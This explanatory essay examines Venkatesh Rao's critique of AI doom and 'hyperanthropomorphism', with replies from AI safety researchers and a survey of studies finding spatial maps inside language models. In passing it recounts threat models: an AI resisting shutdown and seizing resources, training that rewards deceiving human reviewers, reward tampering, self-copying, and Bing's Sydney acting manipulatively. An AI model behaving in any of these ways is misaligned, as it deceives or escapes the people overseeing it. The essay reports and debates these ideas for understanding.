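# Venkatesh Rao's critique of hyperanthropomorphism and AI doom

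## Who Venkatesh Rao is and what he is arguing against

Venkatesh Rao is a writer and independent consultant with a doctorate in aerospace engineering. He ran the blog Ribbonfarm from 2007 to 2024 and now writes the newsletter Contraptions. He criticises the fear that a capable enough AI would endanger humanity in a way no earlier technology has, by pursuing aims that conflict with human interests. In a 2022 essay, Rao argued that people arrive at this fear by crediting machines with "super" versions of traits they only vaguely perceive in themselves, a habit he calls hyperanthropomorphism. In 2026 he turned to the movement organised around the fear. Much of the thinking he attacks developed among bloggers who call themselves rationalists, and he has been active in neighbouring online circles for nearly twenty years.

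### From control theory to Contraptions

Rao earned a degree in mechanical engineering in Mumbai in 1997, then studied systems and control at the University of Michigan. This branch of engineering deals with keeping a machine behaving as desired despite outside disturbances. His dissertation was about how teams of agents form and break up. An agent in this field can be a spacecraft following a control rule, and one of his applications was scheduling telescopes made up of several spacecraft flying together. Rao gives 2004 as the date of his doctorate in his CV, while the Berggruen Institute's *Venkatesh Rao*, a profile from his 2019–20 fellowship there, gives 2003. He was a doctoral candidate until December 2003 and a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell from January 2004, so the two dates probably refer to the same winter.

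At Cornell, Rao worked on coordinating groups of vehicles against an adversary. He joined Xerox as a researcher in August 2006 and led the early development of two web products there before leaving in February 2011. He has worked for himself since March 2011, and has had about thirty corporate clients according to his CV, whose latest entries are from 2018. His project at the Berggruen Institute was on how people's sense of time is changing, and he later proposed using time as the unit for measuring AI.

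According to Ribbonfarm's *History*, Rao started the blog in July 2007, while still at Xerox, and drew his first large audience in 2009 with "The Gervais Principle", an essay on office politics. He announced on Ribbonfarm (2024) that he would stop publishing new posts there after 13 November of that year, his fiftieth birthday. By Rao's count in *Ribbonfarm Resurrected* (2026), the essay that relaunched the site as an archive, 60 people had written for the blog as of November 2024, but 875 of the 1,116 posts were his own. His circle also discussed technology at Refactor Camp, an informal conference that ran seven times between 2012 and 2019, and in the Yak Collective, an online group he helped found in 2020.

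The newsletter dates from 2015 and took the name Contraptions in October 2024. Rao says on its About page that since 5 September 2026 he has used AI at every stage, from the idea to the prose, and that he no longer marks which essays it helped to write. This covers the pieces on AI safety he published that month, including *EA Safety* (2026). He adds that he stands behind what he writes as he always has, "shiftily, inconsistently, and unreliably". He also admits to building his theories on "questionable assumptions, flimsy evidence" because the results are often entertaining to think about.

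Some of what Rao says about his own reliability is a pose, and it doesn't affect whether his arguments about AI are right. But his About page does give a reason not to read too much into any single phrase in the 2026 essays, because he says there that he leaves a chatbot's habitual wording alone unless he actively disagrees with it.

### The argument he opposes

The rationalist community grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson and the self-taught AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in November 2006, according to the EA Forum's history of the movement. In March 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community blog about thinking more accurately and acting more effectively. Its readers took up Bayesian reasoning (treating beliefs as probabilities and revising them as evidence comes in), the study of cognitive bias, and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival).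 Yudkowsky saw these interests as connected. In *Rational Magic* (The New Atlantis, 2023), the journalist Tara Isabella Burton writes that saving the world from a hostile AI was his chief interest from the start.

The case for expecting such an AI is older than today's chatbots. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, set out part of it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Yudkowsky published *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that year, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

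Bostrom uses a thin notion of intelligence, something like skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already put a similar idea into mathematics in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define an agent's intelligence as the weighted sum of its expected rewards across every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Simpler environments count for more, since the weight halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that describes the environment. Nobody can calculate this number exactly, but it shows that one can define general intelligence as success at reaching goals, without describing what goes on inside the agent.

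From there Bostrom argues for what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A planner predicts what each action would lead to, but something else has to settle which outcome counts as better. So Bostrom sees no contradiction in a brilliant machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom answers that skill at planning does not guarantee this, even if there are moral facts to recognise. His thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It leaves open which goals engineers are likely to produce, and much of the later disagreement about AI risk is about that question.

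Very different goals can require some of the same intermediate steps. Omohundro's example is a robot built only to play chess. He argues that unless its designers take special care, it will resist being turned off, since it can't win games while off, and will try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, regardless of who owns them. Bostrom calls the general pattern instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent's final goal, it will usually do better if it survives, keeps its present goals, thinks more clearly and has better technology and more resources. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They showed that in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most reward functions keeps more options open, and being shut down tends to close options off. The theorem is about perfect optimisers,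 and it doesn't establish whether a trained neural network behaves enough like one for the result to apply.

Together, these claims lead to the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. If intelligence does not automatically bring good goals, and power helps with nearly any goal, then a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal has reason to compete with people for control, even without malice. In Yudkowsky's well-known phrasing, the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else.

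None of this depends on the machine being conscious. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect far better than humans in virtually every domain, and he describes this definition as "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. He is concerned with the effects such a system would have. A chess engine protects its queen without feeling anything, and the argument requires goals only in that sense. Yudkowsky even used part of his 2008 chapter to warn readers against anthropomorphism, or imagining an AI as a person with human motives.

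The people Rao criticizes believe they removed the human content from words like "goal" and "intelligence" years ago. For his criticism to succeed, he has to show either that their arguments still rely on some of that content, or that without it the words no longer support such alarming conclusions. Simply pointing out that computers are not conscious would not address their argument.

### The postrationalist label

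In this context, Rao is often called a "postrationalist". The label stuck largely because of *Mapmaker, Mapmaker, Make Me A Map*, which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published on Slate Star Codex in September 2014. It drew the rationalist blogs and related sites as cities on a fantasy continent and placed Rao's blog, Ribbonfarm, in a corner labeled postrationalist. The same corner included the blog of David Chapman, who has a doctorate in AI from MIT and says in *about my sites* that he writes about forms of insight that "respect, but transcend, systematic rationality".

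Some of Alexander's readers did not know what the word meant. One asked under the post, "Can somebody help me understand what on earth the PostRationality movement is?" The first reply was "Insane?" Another reader looked at the blogs' descriptions of themselves and still had no idea. A third read one of the blogs more thoroughly and found nothing that an ordinary LessWrong reader would dispute.

Insiders also disagree about where the word came from. In *Postrationality: An Oral History*, a talk posted on LessWrong, the speaker traces the movement to a house party in Berkeley in 2014 or 2015 and claims to have introduced the name and soon regretted it. A commenter pointed out that Alexander's map was already circulating in 2014, as was a series of posts by the blogger Darcey Riley, and the speaker conceded the point. Riley credited the word to either of two other people and accepted some blame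 for changing its meaning. The pseudonymous writer eigenrobot opens *a postrationalist syllabus*, a reading list, by saying that postrationalism "does not, has not, and never will exist".

Even so, the people who go by the name share the view that rationalist methods are useful but insufficient. The Berkeley circle formed because its members had watched friends go through rationality training without getting better at reaching their own goals. They concluded that working out the right theory on paper was the easy part, and that the missing part was its "integration" into a life. Eigenrobot sees the recurring theme as a broader and subtler idea of what rationality might be, rather than a rejection of it. His example is an essay by Sarah Perry, Ribbonfarm's most frequent contributor after Rao, in which she uses anthropology to explore what apparently irrational rituals might be good for.

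In Burton's less flattering account, most of the postrationalists she met had grown disillusioned with rationalism or effective altruism (the movement to do the most good possible with a given amount of money or effort) and had moved on to meditation, religious ritual or Tarot. She names Rao as one of their leading bloggers.

He fits that description badly, since he never joined the rationalists and so never left them. Ribbonfarm started independently within a year of Overcoming Bias, and the oral history describes it as the link to a wider group that had reached similar doubts from another direction. The label does reflect who was reading him, but it is a poor guide to his views on AI. His argument there depends on what terms like "general intelligence" mean, which any rationalist would accept as a fair question.

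### Friends with footnotes

In the opening of *EA Safety*, published in September 2026, Rao described the relationship as sometimes entertaining, sometimes fraught and "always increasingly asymmetric". Ribbonfarm and Overcoming Bias began at about the same time. He remembers Overcoming Bias as a personal blog, though it had two main authors. It grew into a set of institutions with real influence over the future of AI, while Rao mostly remained a blogger. The two blogs shared readers from the beginning. Writers from the community, such as Jacob Falkovich and David Manheim, wrote guest posts for Ribbonfarm, and many others became Rao's friends, including some deep insiders.

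He calls these people "friends with footnotes". He likes them and thinks they have at least as much integrity as he does, but he does not share their foundational ideas and feels no duty to defend what they say or do. The footnote is the disagreement, which both sides mostly leave alone. Rao says he treats everyone he argues with this way, and that he has generally kept his opinion of an idea private when a friendship was within its "potential blast radius". He suspects the rationalists see him as an avuncular "clown in a postrat box" who is harmless and easy to ignore.

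By this account, he had largely avoided arguing with them about their differences until 2026, apart from some friendly trolling. That is a little hard to reconcile with the essay of four years earlier, in which he told the same community, at length and in public, that its central fear made no sense. Perhaps he sees that essay as a dispute with an idea rather than with the people who hold it, whom he takes on in *EA Safety*. The later piece certainly has a different subject, which Rao calls the EA formation. He uses the term for effective altruism, rationalism, longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions), AI safety research and parts of the AI industry, taken as one connected world.

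Rao writes that he dropped his old reserve because the members of that world have become "too big and consequential to safely ignore". Burton had already reported some of the ties between the rationalists and Silicon Valley, including more than $1 million that the investor Peter Thiel gave to Yudkowsky's research institute. Rao promises a fair-minded account of how the group came to shape the course of AI. He says he is writing for readers who already believe, as he does, that the group's growing power needs a check.

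## The argument that special fears of AI are nonsense

Rao opens *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022) with the fears of AI that he shares. Drones may kill more efficiently than guns, a diagnostic program may misread X-rays, a bad software update may disable whole fleets of Teslas, and trading algorithms may lose billions. He calls these normal engineering risks and puts nuclear weapons in the same class. Such risks can be very serious, but engineers know how to go about managing them. He calls the fear of AI as a unique kind of threat a special fear, and ranks it with the fear of ghosts or of hell. He objects that people who hold it cannot say clearly what they are afraid of, which is different from saying that the danger is improbable.

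### Dragons on the map

Rao blames the terms "sentience", "consciousness", "intentionality", "self-awareness" and "general intelligence", which he calls pseudo-traits. He considers most talk that uses them "philosophical nonsense", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. It refers to sentences that read well but have no meaning definite enough to be right or wrong, such as his example "Water is triangular". He does think something real lies behind the words, and compares them to the dragons on old sea charts. Sailors who prepare for dragons with spears and spells may find the spears useful against sharks, but only by luck, and the spells are wasted effort.

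Rao accepts that some philosophers, such as Ned Block on consciousness and Michael Bratman on intention, use these terms sensibly because they give them narrower meanings. His target is informal talk, which he puts at about 90% of the popular discussion. That leaves out much of the argument he wants to defeat, since Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is similarly narrow. *Responding to 'Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism'*, a long reply on LessWrong, objects that Rao never names who provoked him and that most alignment researchers use these words carefully.

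### What it is like to be a salamander

Rao replaces the five terms with one idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like to be a bat. Nagel meant what it is like for the bat, which a person wearing a sonar helmet would barely experience. Rao calls this quality SIILTBness, from "something it is like to be." He thinks people use all the pseudo-traits to try to describe it, and adds that it involves a coherent experience of the world. He assumes, without argument, that every animal at least as complex as a salamander has it.

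Rao doubts that a computer could have experiences, but he grants for the sake of argument that computation can produce them. He imagines an engineer who replaces a salamander's neurons, one at a time, with silicon circuits that do the same job, until the animal has become robot A. The engineer also builds robot B from scratch to the same design, and the two behave alike. The procedure may have slowly killed the salamander, so that neither robot experiences anything. Robot A may have kept the animal's point of view while B has none, or both may have one. Rao finds none of these possibilities obviously right. But he can't think of a good reason why experience must vanish during the replacement, so he accepts that a computer might have it.

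He chose a salamander because salamanders are not clever, and he thinks SIILTBness has almost nothing to do with intelligence. For a special fear of an AI to make sense, he argues, there must be something it is like to be the AI, and its experience must be "an enhanced entanglement with reality relative to our own", which he calls hyperness. He says people argue almost entirely about hyperness, though nobody has established even a salamander's level of experience in GPT-3 or the image generator DALL-E 2, two of the best-known systems when he wrote.

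Rao lost many LessWrong readers at this point. One gave up early because the essay seemed to be about consciousness, which plays little part in the fears described on the site. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, guessed that Rao thinks a system must have experiences to act effectively in the world. Rao's argument needs a premise like this, because the standard argument for AI risk requires only a system that is good at reaching its goals. But his thought experiment doesn't support the premise, since robot B catches as many worms as robot A even if it experiences nothing.

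### The bus timetable

According to Rao, people get from "intelligent" to "superintelligent" by counting something, such as how many moves ahead a player can think. If a person thinks two moves ahead and a program thinks thirty, they conclude that the program has more of the same intelligence. They then treat AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, as proof that superintelligence is a coherent idea.

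Rao answers that intelligence can't consist of the number of moves something thinks ahead, and he uses a printed bus timetable to show why. If each departure counts as a move, a timetable that lists 1,000 departures before the pattern repeats "thinks" 1,000 moves ahead, and anyone who can't memorise it is less intelligent than a sheet of paper. Nobody believes this. So a rising curve for moves ahead, or for the number of parameters in a network, doesn't show that intelligence is rising too.

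One LessWrong reader objected that the timetable goes wrong as soon as roadworks divert the bus, because it can't correct its own predictions. That is true, but it supports Rao's point, since it shows that looking ahead is of little use without the ability to adjust. Legg and Hutter's score for success across many environments is a better measure. A timetable gives the same output whatever happens, so it scores well only in environments where that output happens to be right, and its total is low. The example therefore shows that looking ahead is a crude measure of intelligence, but it doesn't undermine Legg and Hutter's definition. Rao could still object that the score depends on how the environments are weighted, and that a different weighting might reverse the ranking of two agents.

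Rao (2021) had made a similar complaint a year earlier in a Twitter thread, *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*. He attacked the belief that machines will soon surpass people and cause an abrupt break in history. He compared hoping to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) by improving today's AI to hoping to improve airplanes until they turn into a time machine. He added that humans aren't general intelligences either. A computer can in principle run any program, but he thinks it is a mistake to apply that precise idea of generality to intelligence.

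Much of the thread is about the worriers themselves. Rao says that the firmest believers in AGI also tend to think they are the smartest people around. Because they have done well in a civilisation that rewards cleverness, they imagine that something cleverer will take it over. This may be true of some people, but their vanity isn't evidence that they are wrong. His argument that intelligence has diminishing returns is more useful. He points out that people with record IQ scores often lead unremarkable lives. But this evidence comes from the narrow range of human minds. A person with a record IQ still thinks at human speed and can't make copies of themselves.

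### Eight steps to a superintelligence

Rao thinks that sincere believers reach their fear by a chain of reasoning that they mostly don't notice:

1. Words like "intelligence" need SIILTBness to anchor them.
2. People skip past it and start with intelligence.
3. They extrapolate intelligence from some measurable part of it, such as moves ahead.
4. They turn the measure back into the trait, so that twice the moves means twice the intelligence.
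5. They assume that other traits, such as sentience, are growing in parallel.
6. They quietly give the resulting bundle a point of view and call it "AGI" or "superintelligence".
7. They work out how this being would behave from its supposed super-traits.
8. They conclude that it is a unique kind of threat, and that "aligning" it differs from ordinary engineering.

This description fits a certain kind of magazine article better than it fits the research literature. *Responding to 'Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism'* offers two examples from 2022. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, imagined a company that trains one network on many difficult tasks and rewards it when human reviewers like the results. Such training favours long-range planning and predicting what the reviewers will approve, so it may also favour deceiving them. Richard Ngo, another researcher, started from faults already seen in trained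 networks, such as tampering with the reward signal in toy environments, and asked what would happen as the networks grew more capable. Neither forecast depends on a sentient machine or a count of moves. Rao could dispute both, but he would have to address their details.

### What the thermostat concedes

Rao also weakens his own case with the example of a thermostat. When he sets it to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, he says, he aligns the intentions of a very simple intelligence with his own and solves the alignment problem. Here "intention" has a clear meaning. He accuses his opponents of a motte-and-bailey, defending a modest claim under attack and returning to a bold one afterwards, because they use the word "intention" for thermostats, paperclip maximisers and inscrutable machine gods alike.

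Making a thermostat more capable doesn't make its "intention" any less clear, as long as its target stays the same, and the machine doesn't need a point of view at any stage. With a weather forecast, it can start heating before a cold night. If it can buy electricity, it can compare ways of keeping the house warm. If it can write and run its own software to keep the house at 68 degrees, it will have a wide choice of methods, some of which the owner would hate.

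Rao trained as a control engineer, so he is well placed to say where this chain breaks, but he instead asks others to show that "general" intelligence is a coherent extension of what a simple chip does. That is a reasonable request, but it concerns the range of tasks a machine can handle, which engineers can test without settling anything about experience. He mentions in passing that he considers optimisation theory, the mathematics of choosing whatever scores best, a nonsensical way to describe beings with SIILTBness. Even if he is right, the theory could still describe machines without SIILTBness, which are the ones at issue.

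Another reader of the essay made the same point without assuming a machine mind. Suppose someone had enough computing power to simulate every possible robot design and pick the one that best achieved some target. The chosen design could be disastrous, even though there is nothing it is like to be a search. Evolution also produces deadly viruses without being an agent.

### Why Rao thinks AI needs a body

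His best attempt to connect experience with ability is the idea of worldlike experience. The psychologist William James described a baby's experience as a "blooming, buzzing confusion". Rao says the confusion clears up because there is a real world with a structure to discover. Things within reach are fully three-dimensional, distant things change predictably as the child moves, and the sky looks flat. This structure helps the child learn to separate itself from everything else, and later to recognise other minds.

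Rao calls the scraped internet a "random junk-heap" that isn't about anything in the way a baby's visual field is about the world. At best, he says, a model trained on it has a dreamlike experience. It might pick up a sense of time from the order of its training data, but not of space, distance or relative arrangement. Such a model could be dangerous in the way a psychotic stranger with a brick is, which Rao considers less than human rather than more.

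Rao does allow that one kind of AI, given enough structured sensory data, might become a superintelligence that warrants a special fear. It would be situated, with a location and a boundary between itself and the rest of the world, and embodied, which means made of matter that it cares about protecting. Both ideas come from his earlier writing about robots. He thinks such a superintelligence is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

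Rao doesn't strictly require a physical body. He is willing to grant AlphaGo Zero a very limited worldlike experience, gained by playing on a simulated board. Developers now train language models on software tasks in which the model runs a command, gets a result and tries again. A computer's file system responds to the model's actions and constrains them at least as much as a Go board does, so this concession matters more now than it did in 2022.

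Byrnes replied that if powerful AI needs a body, people will eventually give it one, and the case for worrying stays much the same. He asked Rao which of three things he believed: that nobody will ever build such an AI, that it won't want to crush humanity, or that it won't be able to. Byrnes rejected all three, arguing that "never" is a long time, that nobody has solved alignment, and that engineers will eventually run something like the mathematician John von Neumann's brain at 100 times the speed, in as many copies as they like.

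Rao didn't pick one. He answered that an AI with full SIILTBness would automatically have properties that make alignment a matter of normal engineering, closer to "aligning" with sharks or SARS-CoV-2. More computing power wouldn't change this, he wrote, because the difficulty is in coping with reality, and the returns on computation level off. He suspects humans are already close to the limit, which may be why evolution hasn't produced anything smarter.

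Another commenter took this to mean that the AI wouldn't be able to, and disagreed, because people who want to seize a government need accomplices they can trust, while a program can copy itself. Even an AI that only did what human hackers do, but faster, might encrypt most of the world's hard disks. Rao said that normal risk management covers this too, and that further debate would be as futile as one between creationists and evolutionists.

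Rao's claim about a ceiling is empirical, and evolution is weak evidence for it. Brains use a lot of energy and have to fit through a birth canal, and neither constraint applies to a data centre. His comparison with a virus weakens his case, because SARS-CoV-2 killed millions of people despite falling far below his salamander line. He conceded in the same answer that humanity isn't "doing great against viruses".

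Normal engineering is also a very broad category. *Responding to 'Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism'* points out that bridges mostly fail one at a time, engineers understand thermostats well, and neither tries to deceive an inspector. The reply, written by someone who spent 18 years in financial markets, considers trading algorithms the closest of Rao's examples to AI, because markets are opaque, tightly connected, and full of people gaming the measures that decide their pay. Engineers usually improve a design after it fails, but they might not get a second attempt if a misaligned AI were in use everywhere before anyone noticed the fault.

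### Can a model learn space from text?

Researchers can test Rao's claim that internet data can teach a model time but not space. Louwerse and Zwaan had already provided some evidence against it in 2009 by recovering the rough relative positions of cities from word statistics. The year after Rao's essay, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested Meta's Llama-2 models. They fed in the names of 39,585 places, recorded the network's internal activity at the end of each name, and fitted a linear formula to predict latitude and longitude from that activity. For the largest model, the formula explained 91% of the variation in position among places they had held back (an R² of 0.91), but only 36% for sites within New York City. When they held back whole countries, their error measure rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where guessing gives 0.5. The formula tended to put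 a missing country in the right direction but in the wrong spot.

Why would text contain a map? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often words appear near each other. Suppose that for two place names *i* and *j* this depends only on the distance between the places:

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance)

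P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of the two names, and C measures how much more or less often than chance they appear together. A simple model that learns only from these counts gives each word a list of numbers. Karkada and colleagues proved that, for evenly spaced words, these numbers rise and fall in regular waves across the map. A weighted sum of the waves recovers an approximate location. The same mathematics arranges the months in a circle, and the circle remains even if the researchers delete every sentence that mentions two months, because so many other words vary with the seasons. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries, including those of musical chords.

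Internet text is about the world in at least one measurable way. People write about the places they live in, and their word choices reflect the distances between those places. But if plain word counts hold this much geography, finding it inside a language model proves less than it first seemed to. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the Llama-2 test with fixed word vectors, which only summarise which other words each word tends to appear near. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which can distinguish places that share a name, reached 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for the smallest Llama-2 on the same places. Llama-2 was more precise, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km. However, placing everything at the average position for its country would give an R² of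 about 0.96, and no system Barenholtz tested could locate places on a continent left out of the fitting. He concludes that this kind of test can't establish that language models have a map, though they may still have one.

Other researchers alter a model's internal activity and watch what the model does. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2 short descriptions of where 61 objects stood in relation to one another. Within a three-dimensional slice of the model's activity, "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the sum of "above" and "left" came within one degree of "diagonally above and left". In the full activity, that sum and the diagonal direction were about 66 degrees apart, so the geometry depends on the choice of slice. Pushing the activity along these directions shifted the model's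 answers, which suggests that the model uses them.

Two other works are more cautious. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses an experiment in which Chen and colleagues shifted a model's internal position for a city away from its true location, and the model got worse at naming the city's country. The paper objects that a model trained only to predict text shouldn't be judged by geographical accuracy. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports weaker results on spatial reasoning tasks, with R² peaking at 0.37 to 0.40, and describes the spatial information as fragmented and mostly specific to each task.

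The clearest case of a model using a map comes from a simpler setting. Vafa and colleagues had trained a network on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. In 2024 they reconstructed a street map from its output, got a tangle, and concluded that it hadn't learned the city. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the version trained on random routes. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. They also edited the taxi's internal position to a spot beside its destination, and for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model then made the correct final turn in at least one trial. The tangle came from interference between intersections, because the network packs 4,516 of them into a small part of its activity. On unusually long journeys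 it sometimes confuses them, and 8.5% of those rides included an impossible turn.

Lists of turns are much more orderly than text from the internet, so a chatbot may not have learned anything as precise. But the network had no eyes or body and never saw a coordinate, and it still learned the layout of a city and kept track of its own position in it. Rao could reply that a position on a map is very different from a self with a boundary, and that there is still nothing it is like to be the taxi. That may well be true, but the model still reached its destination on 81% of the long test journeys.

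## What Rao thinks AI is instead

If AI isn't a superior kind of mind, something else must explain why it beats people at chess, writes passable essays and finds its way around a city it has never seen. Rao has offered several explanations, most of them in a series of newsletter essays called Mediocre Computing. They don't form a single theory and aren't always consistent. Each comes with expectations about where AI is heading, and by late 2026 there was enough evidence to check some of those expectations.

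### Artificial time

In "Superhistory, Not Superintelligence", published in May 2021, Rao suggests thinking about AI in terms of time. He describes a trained system as holding a huge store of digested experience that could be measured in human years. He calls this store "artificial time" and thinks people can attach it to their own minds like a prosthetic. Someone writing with a good AI assistant would in effect write like a person a thousand years older. "Superhistory" is his name for the accelerated past in which machines accumulate this experience.

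Rao's idea starts from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a 2009 paper by Google researchers. He takes its lesson to be that simple algorithms with more data beat complex algorithms with less. Humans can't take full advantage of this because they can't pool raw experience. A reader of Rao's essay gets the conclusions he reached with one limited mind, but not the experience he drew them from. Self-driving cars can each learn from the miles that all the others drive. Training on so much data takes very powerful computers, but using the result takes far less computing power, and Rao thinks this lets one person benefit from centuries of machine experience.

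His main example is Magnus Carlsen, who took the world chess title from Viswanathan Anand in 2013. Carlsen was 21 years younger, but he had grown up playing against computers. Rao calls him a "latent centaur", after the teams of human and machine that compete in centaur chess, and says that in experience he might be 200 years old. The example is weaker than it looks, because the chess programs of Carlsen's youth mostly didn't learn from data. Programmers wrote the rules for judging a position by hand, and the programs won by searching enormous numbers of positions. Carlsen may well have learned a lot from them, but they were good at looking many moves ahead, the ability Rao later mocked with his bus timetable.

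Rao admits that he made up his numbers. A rough calculation, which is an illustration and not his, shows how a real estimate might go. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words a day, or about 44 million a year. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words and fragments of words), which is roughly 225 billion words. The reader would need about 5,100 years to finish:

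225 billion ÷ 44 million ≈ 5,100

Rao wrote that the pyramids of Egypt are "mere babies" compared with GPT-3. By this estimate, the Great Pyramid is only about five centuries younger.

The figure doesn't account for practice or for what a system gained from its reading. A large network and a small one trained on the same text have the same age, though the large one is usually far more capable. The figure also doesn't discount repetition, which Rao thinks matters a great deal. He guesses that a century of life in a stable town of 10,000 people, or a million human-years, contains about 230 years of distinct experience, because everyone there lives in much the same way. The same discount would shrink GPT-3's 5,100 years to about 14 months. The internet is surely more varied than one town, but nobody knows by how much, so a fair estimate could fall almost anywhere between 14 months and 5,100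 years.

Rao expects machines to outgrow human data in other fields through practice, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. An AI that learns hiring from past interviews will copy the interviewers' biases. But he predicts that if someone turned hiring into a game the AI could play against itself, it would pick surprising candidates who turned out to be excellent. Hiring is hard to turn into such a game because a computer can use the rules of Go to determine who won, but has no comparable way to determine who would have been a good employee. This kind of learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of mathematics and programming.

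### A person made of text

In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, startled its first users by turning manipulative, paranoid or needy. In *Text is All You Need*, Rao (2023) concluded that personhood is simpler than people had thought. By personhood he means the ability to get another person to treat you as a person, without irony, and to feel treated as one in return. He borrows the philosopher Martin Buber's distinction between relating to someone as a "you" and to something as an "it". Rao concedes that the definition is circular, but he thinks it works if everyone can agree on one person to start from. The volleyball that Tom Hanks's character talks to in *Cast Away* doesn't qualify, because at some level he knows he is pretending, whereas some of Sydney's users couldn't help pitying it.

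Rao compares this with acting. Agatha Christie created the detective Hercule Poirot, presumably drawing on people she had known. The actor David Suchet absorbed her text and added some tricks, such as clenching a penny between his buttocks to get the walk right, and viewers forgot they were watching Suchet. A chatbot does the work of both the writer and the actor, using text from the internet as its material. Rao was surprised that it could do this without a body, consciousness or any feel for physical things.

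This doesn't strictly contradict his claim the year before that a heap of internet text couldn't give rise to a subject with a world of its own, though it sounds like a retreat. Personhood in this sense depends on how others respond, and Rao still thinks that a person made of text is missing something, namely doubt. He takes the idea from Descartes, who argued that we can't doubt our own existence while we are doubting. Rao says that to doubt, a mind must be aware that its words might not match the world, so it needs contact with more than words. Sydney's expressions of doubt struck him as "off", like a colour-blind person's clever descriptions of colours. He continued to argue that the fullest kind of AI would need a body.

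The two essays are consistent, but in the second Rao moves much closer to his critics on LessWrong, who had argued that what an AI does to the world doesn't depend on whether it has experiences. He now says that text is enough for thinking, and he treats thinking as roughly equivalent to the ability to see others as persons and be seen as one. On this view, a system with no inner life can think, form relationships and make people feel sorry for it.

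Doubt is also a weak dividing line. One reader commented on the essay that it should be fairly easy to build a chatbot that convinces people it is full of doubt, though that would only be another performance. In practice, when a model writes a program, runs it and gets an error, the error is evidence that the model's description of the program was wrong. Today's systems act on such evidence many times in one task. This may not be doubt as Descartes understood it, but it lets the model find and correct the same mistakes that doubt would.

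### A camera

The newsletter's description for a time listed "A Camera, not an Engine" among its themes. The phrase reverses the title of *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), in which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that financial models had changed the markets they were meant to describe. In Rao's metaphor, AI is an instrument that reveals structure already present in data, as a camera records a scene it didn't make. People don't take a complicated landscape in a photograph as evidence that the camera is intelligent or has desires.

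Good evidence supports part of this. Karkada and colleagues showed that how often place names occur near each other already contains a rough map of the world, so a network that learns the map has found something that was already there. But unlike a camera, which doesn't use its pictures, the network trained on Manhattan taxi routes used its map to steer, and developers now give language models tools to act on what they find. MacKenzie's original title fits AI too, since people publish what they write with AI, and later models train on it.

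### Why mediocrity matters

Rao thinks Sydney alarmed people because it was ordinary. Computers had already beaten the world's best Go players, but very few people have built their identity on being the best at Go. Rao writes that billions have built theirs on holding banal opinions about television, writing pedestrian essays and agonising over relationships. This may explain some of the shock of early 2023, but it can't explain the rationalists' fear of AI, which was at least fifteen years old by then.

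Rao uses "mediocre" almost as a compliment. In *Why mediocrity seems to be the key to innovation in evolution*, he told the podcaster Matthew Sheffield that a mediocre system has spare capacity because it isn't tuned so tightly to its present task that it can't do anything else. His model is evolution, which he says people wrongly imagine as a process that perfects things. For example, the small bones of the mammalian ear evolved from jaw bones. In his account, this was possible because early jaws were stronger than they needed to be, and the surplus became available for hearing.

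He sees the same pattern in *The Mundanity of Excellence*, the sociologist Daniel Chambliss's study of competitive swimmers. As Rao tells it, once future Olympians win regularly, they change their technique or their coach and move up a level, where they are average again, instead of staying to break the lower league's records. An aeroplane, by contrast, is far faster than any runner, but its excellence at one thing suggests that it can't do others, and nobody worries that it will become capable of philosophy. Rao finds AI exciting because it fumbles at so many things, and he expects it to stay open-ended for a very long time.

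This argument is attractive, but it is hard to reconcile with his denial that intelligence can be general. In the same interview he blames the idea of general intelligence on the statistics of IQ tests, and says computers will be better than people at some things and worse at others. Yet the potential he sees in a mediocre machine is its ability to take up new tasks, which is most of what Legg and Hutter were trying to measure. Mediocrity also isn't a limit in his own example, since the swimmers reach the Olympics.

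Rao told Sheffield that anyone who says AI can't do something should add "yet", because such claims usually rest on the speaker's pet theory, and he admitted to having one himself. When he first tried to discuss consciousness with a chatbot, he found it worse than a bad student. Two or three years later, it could challenge his views. If he is right about adding "yet", he should add it to his own claim that text can't produce doubt.

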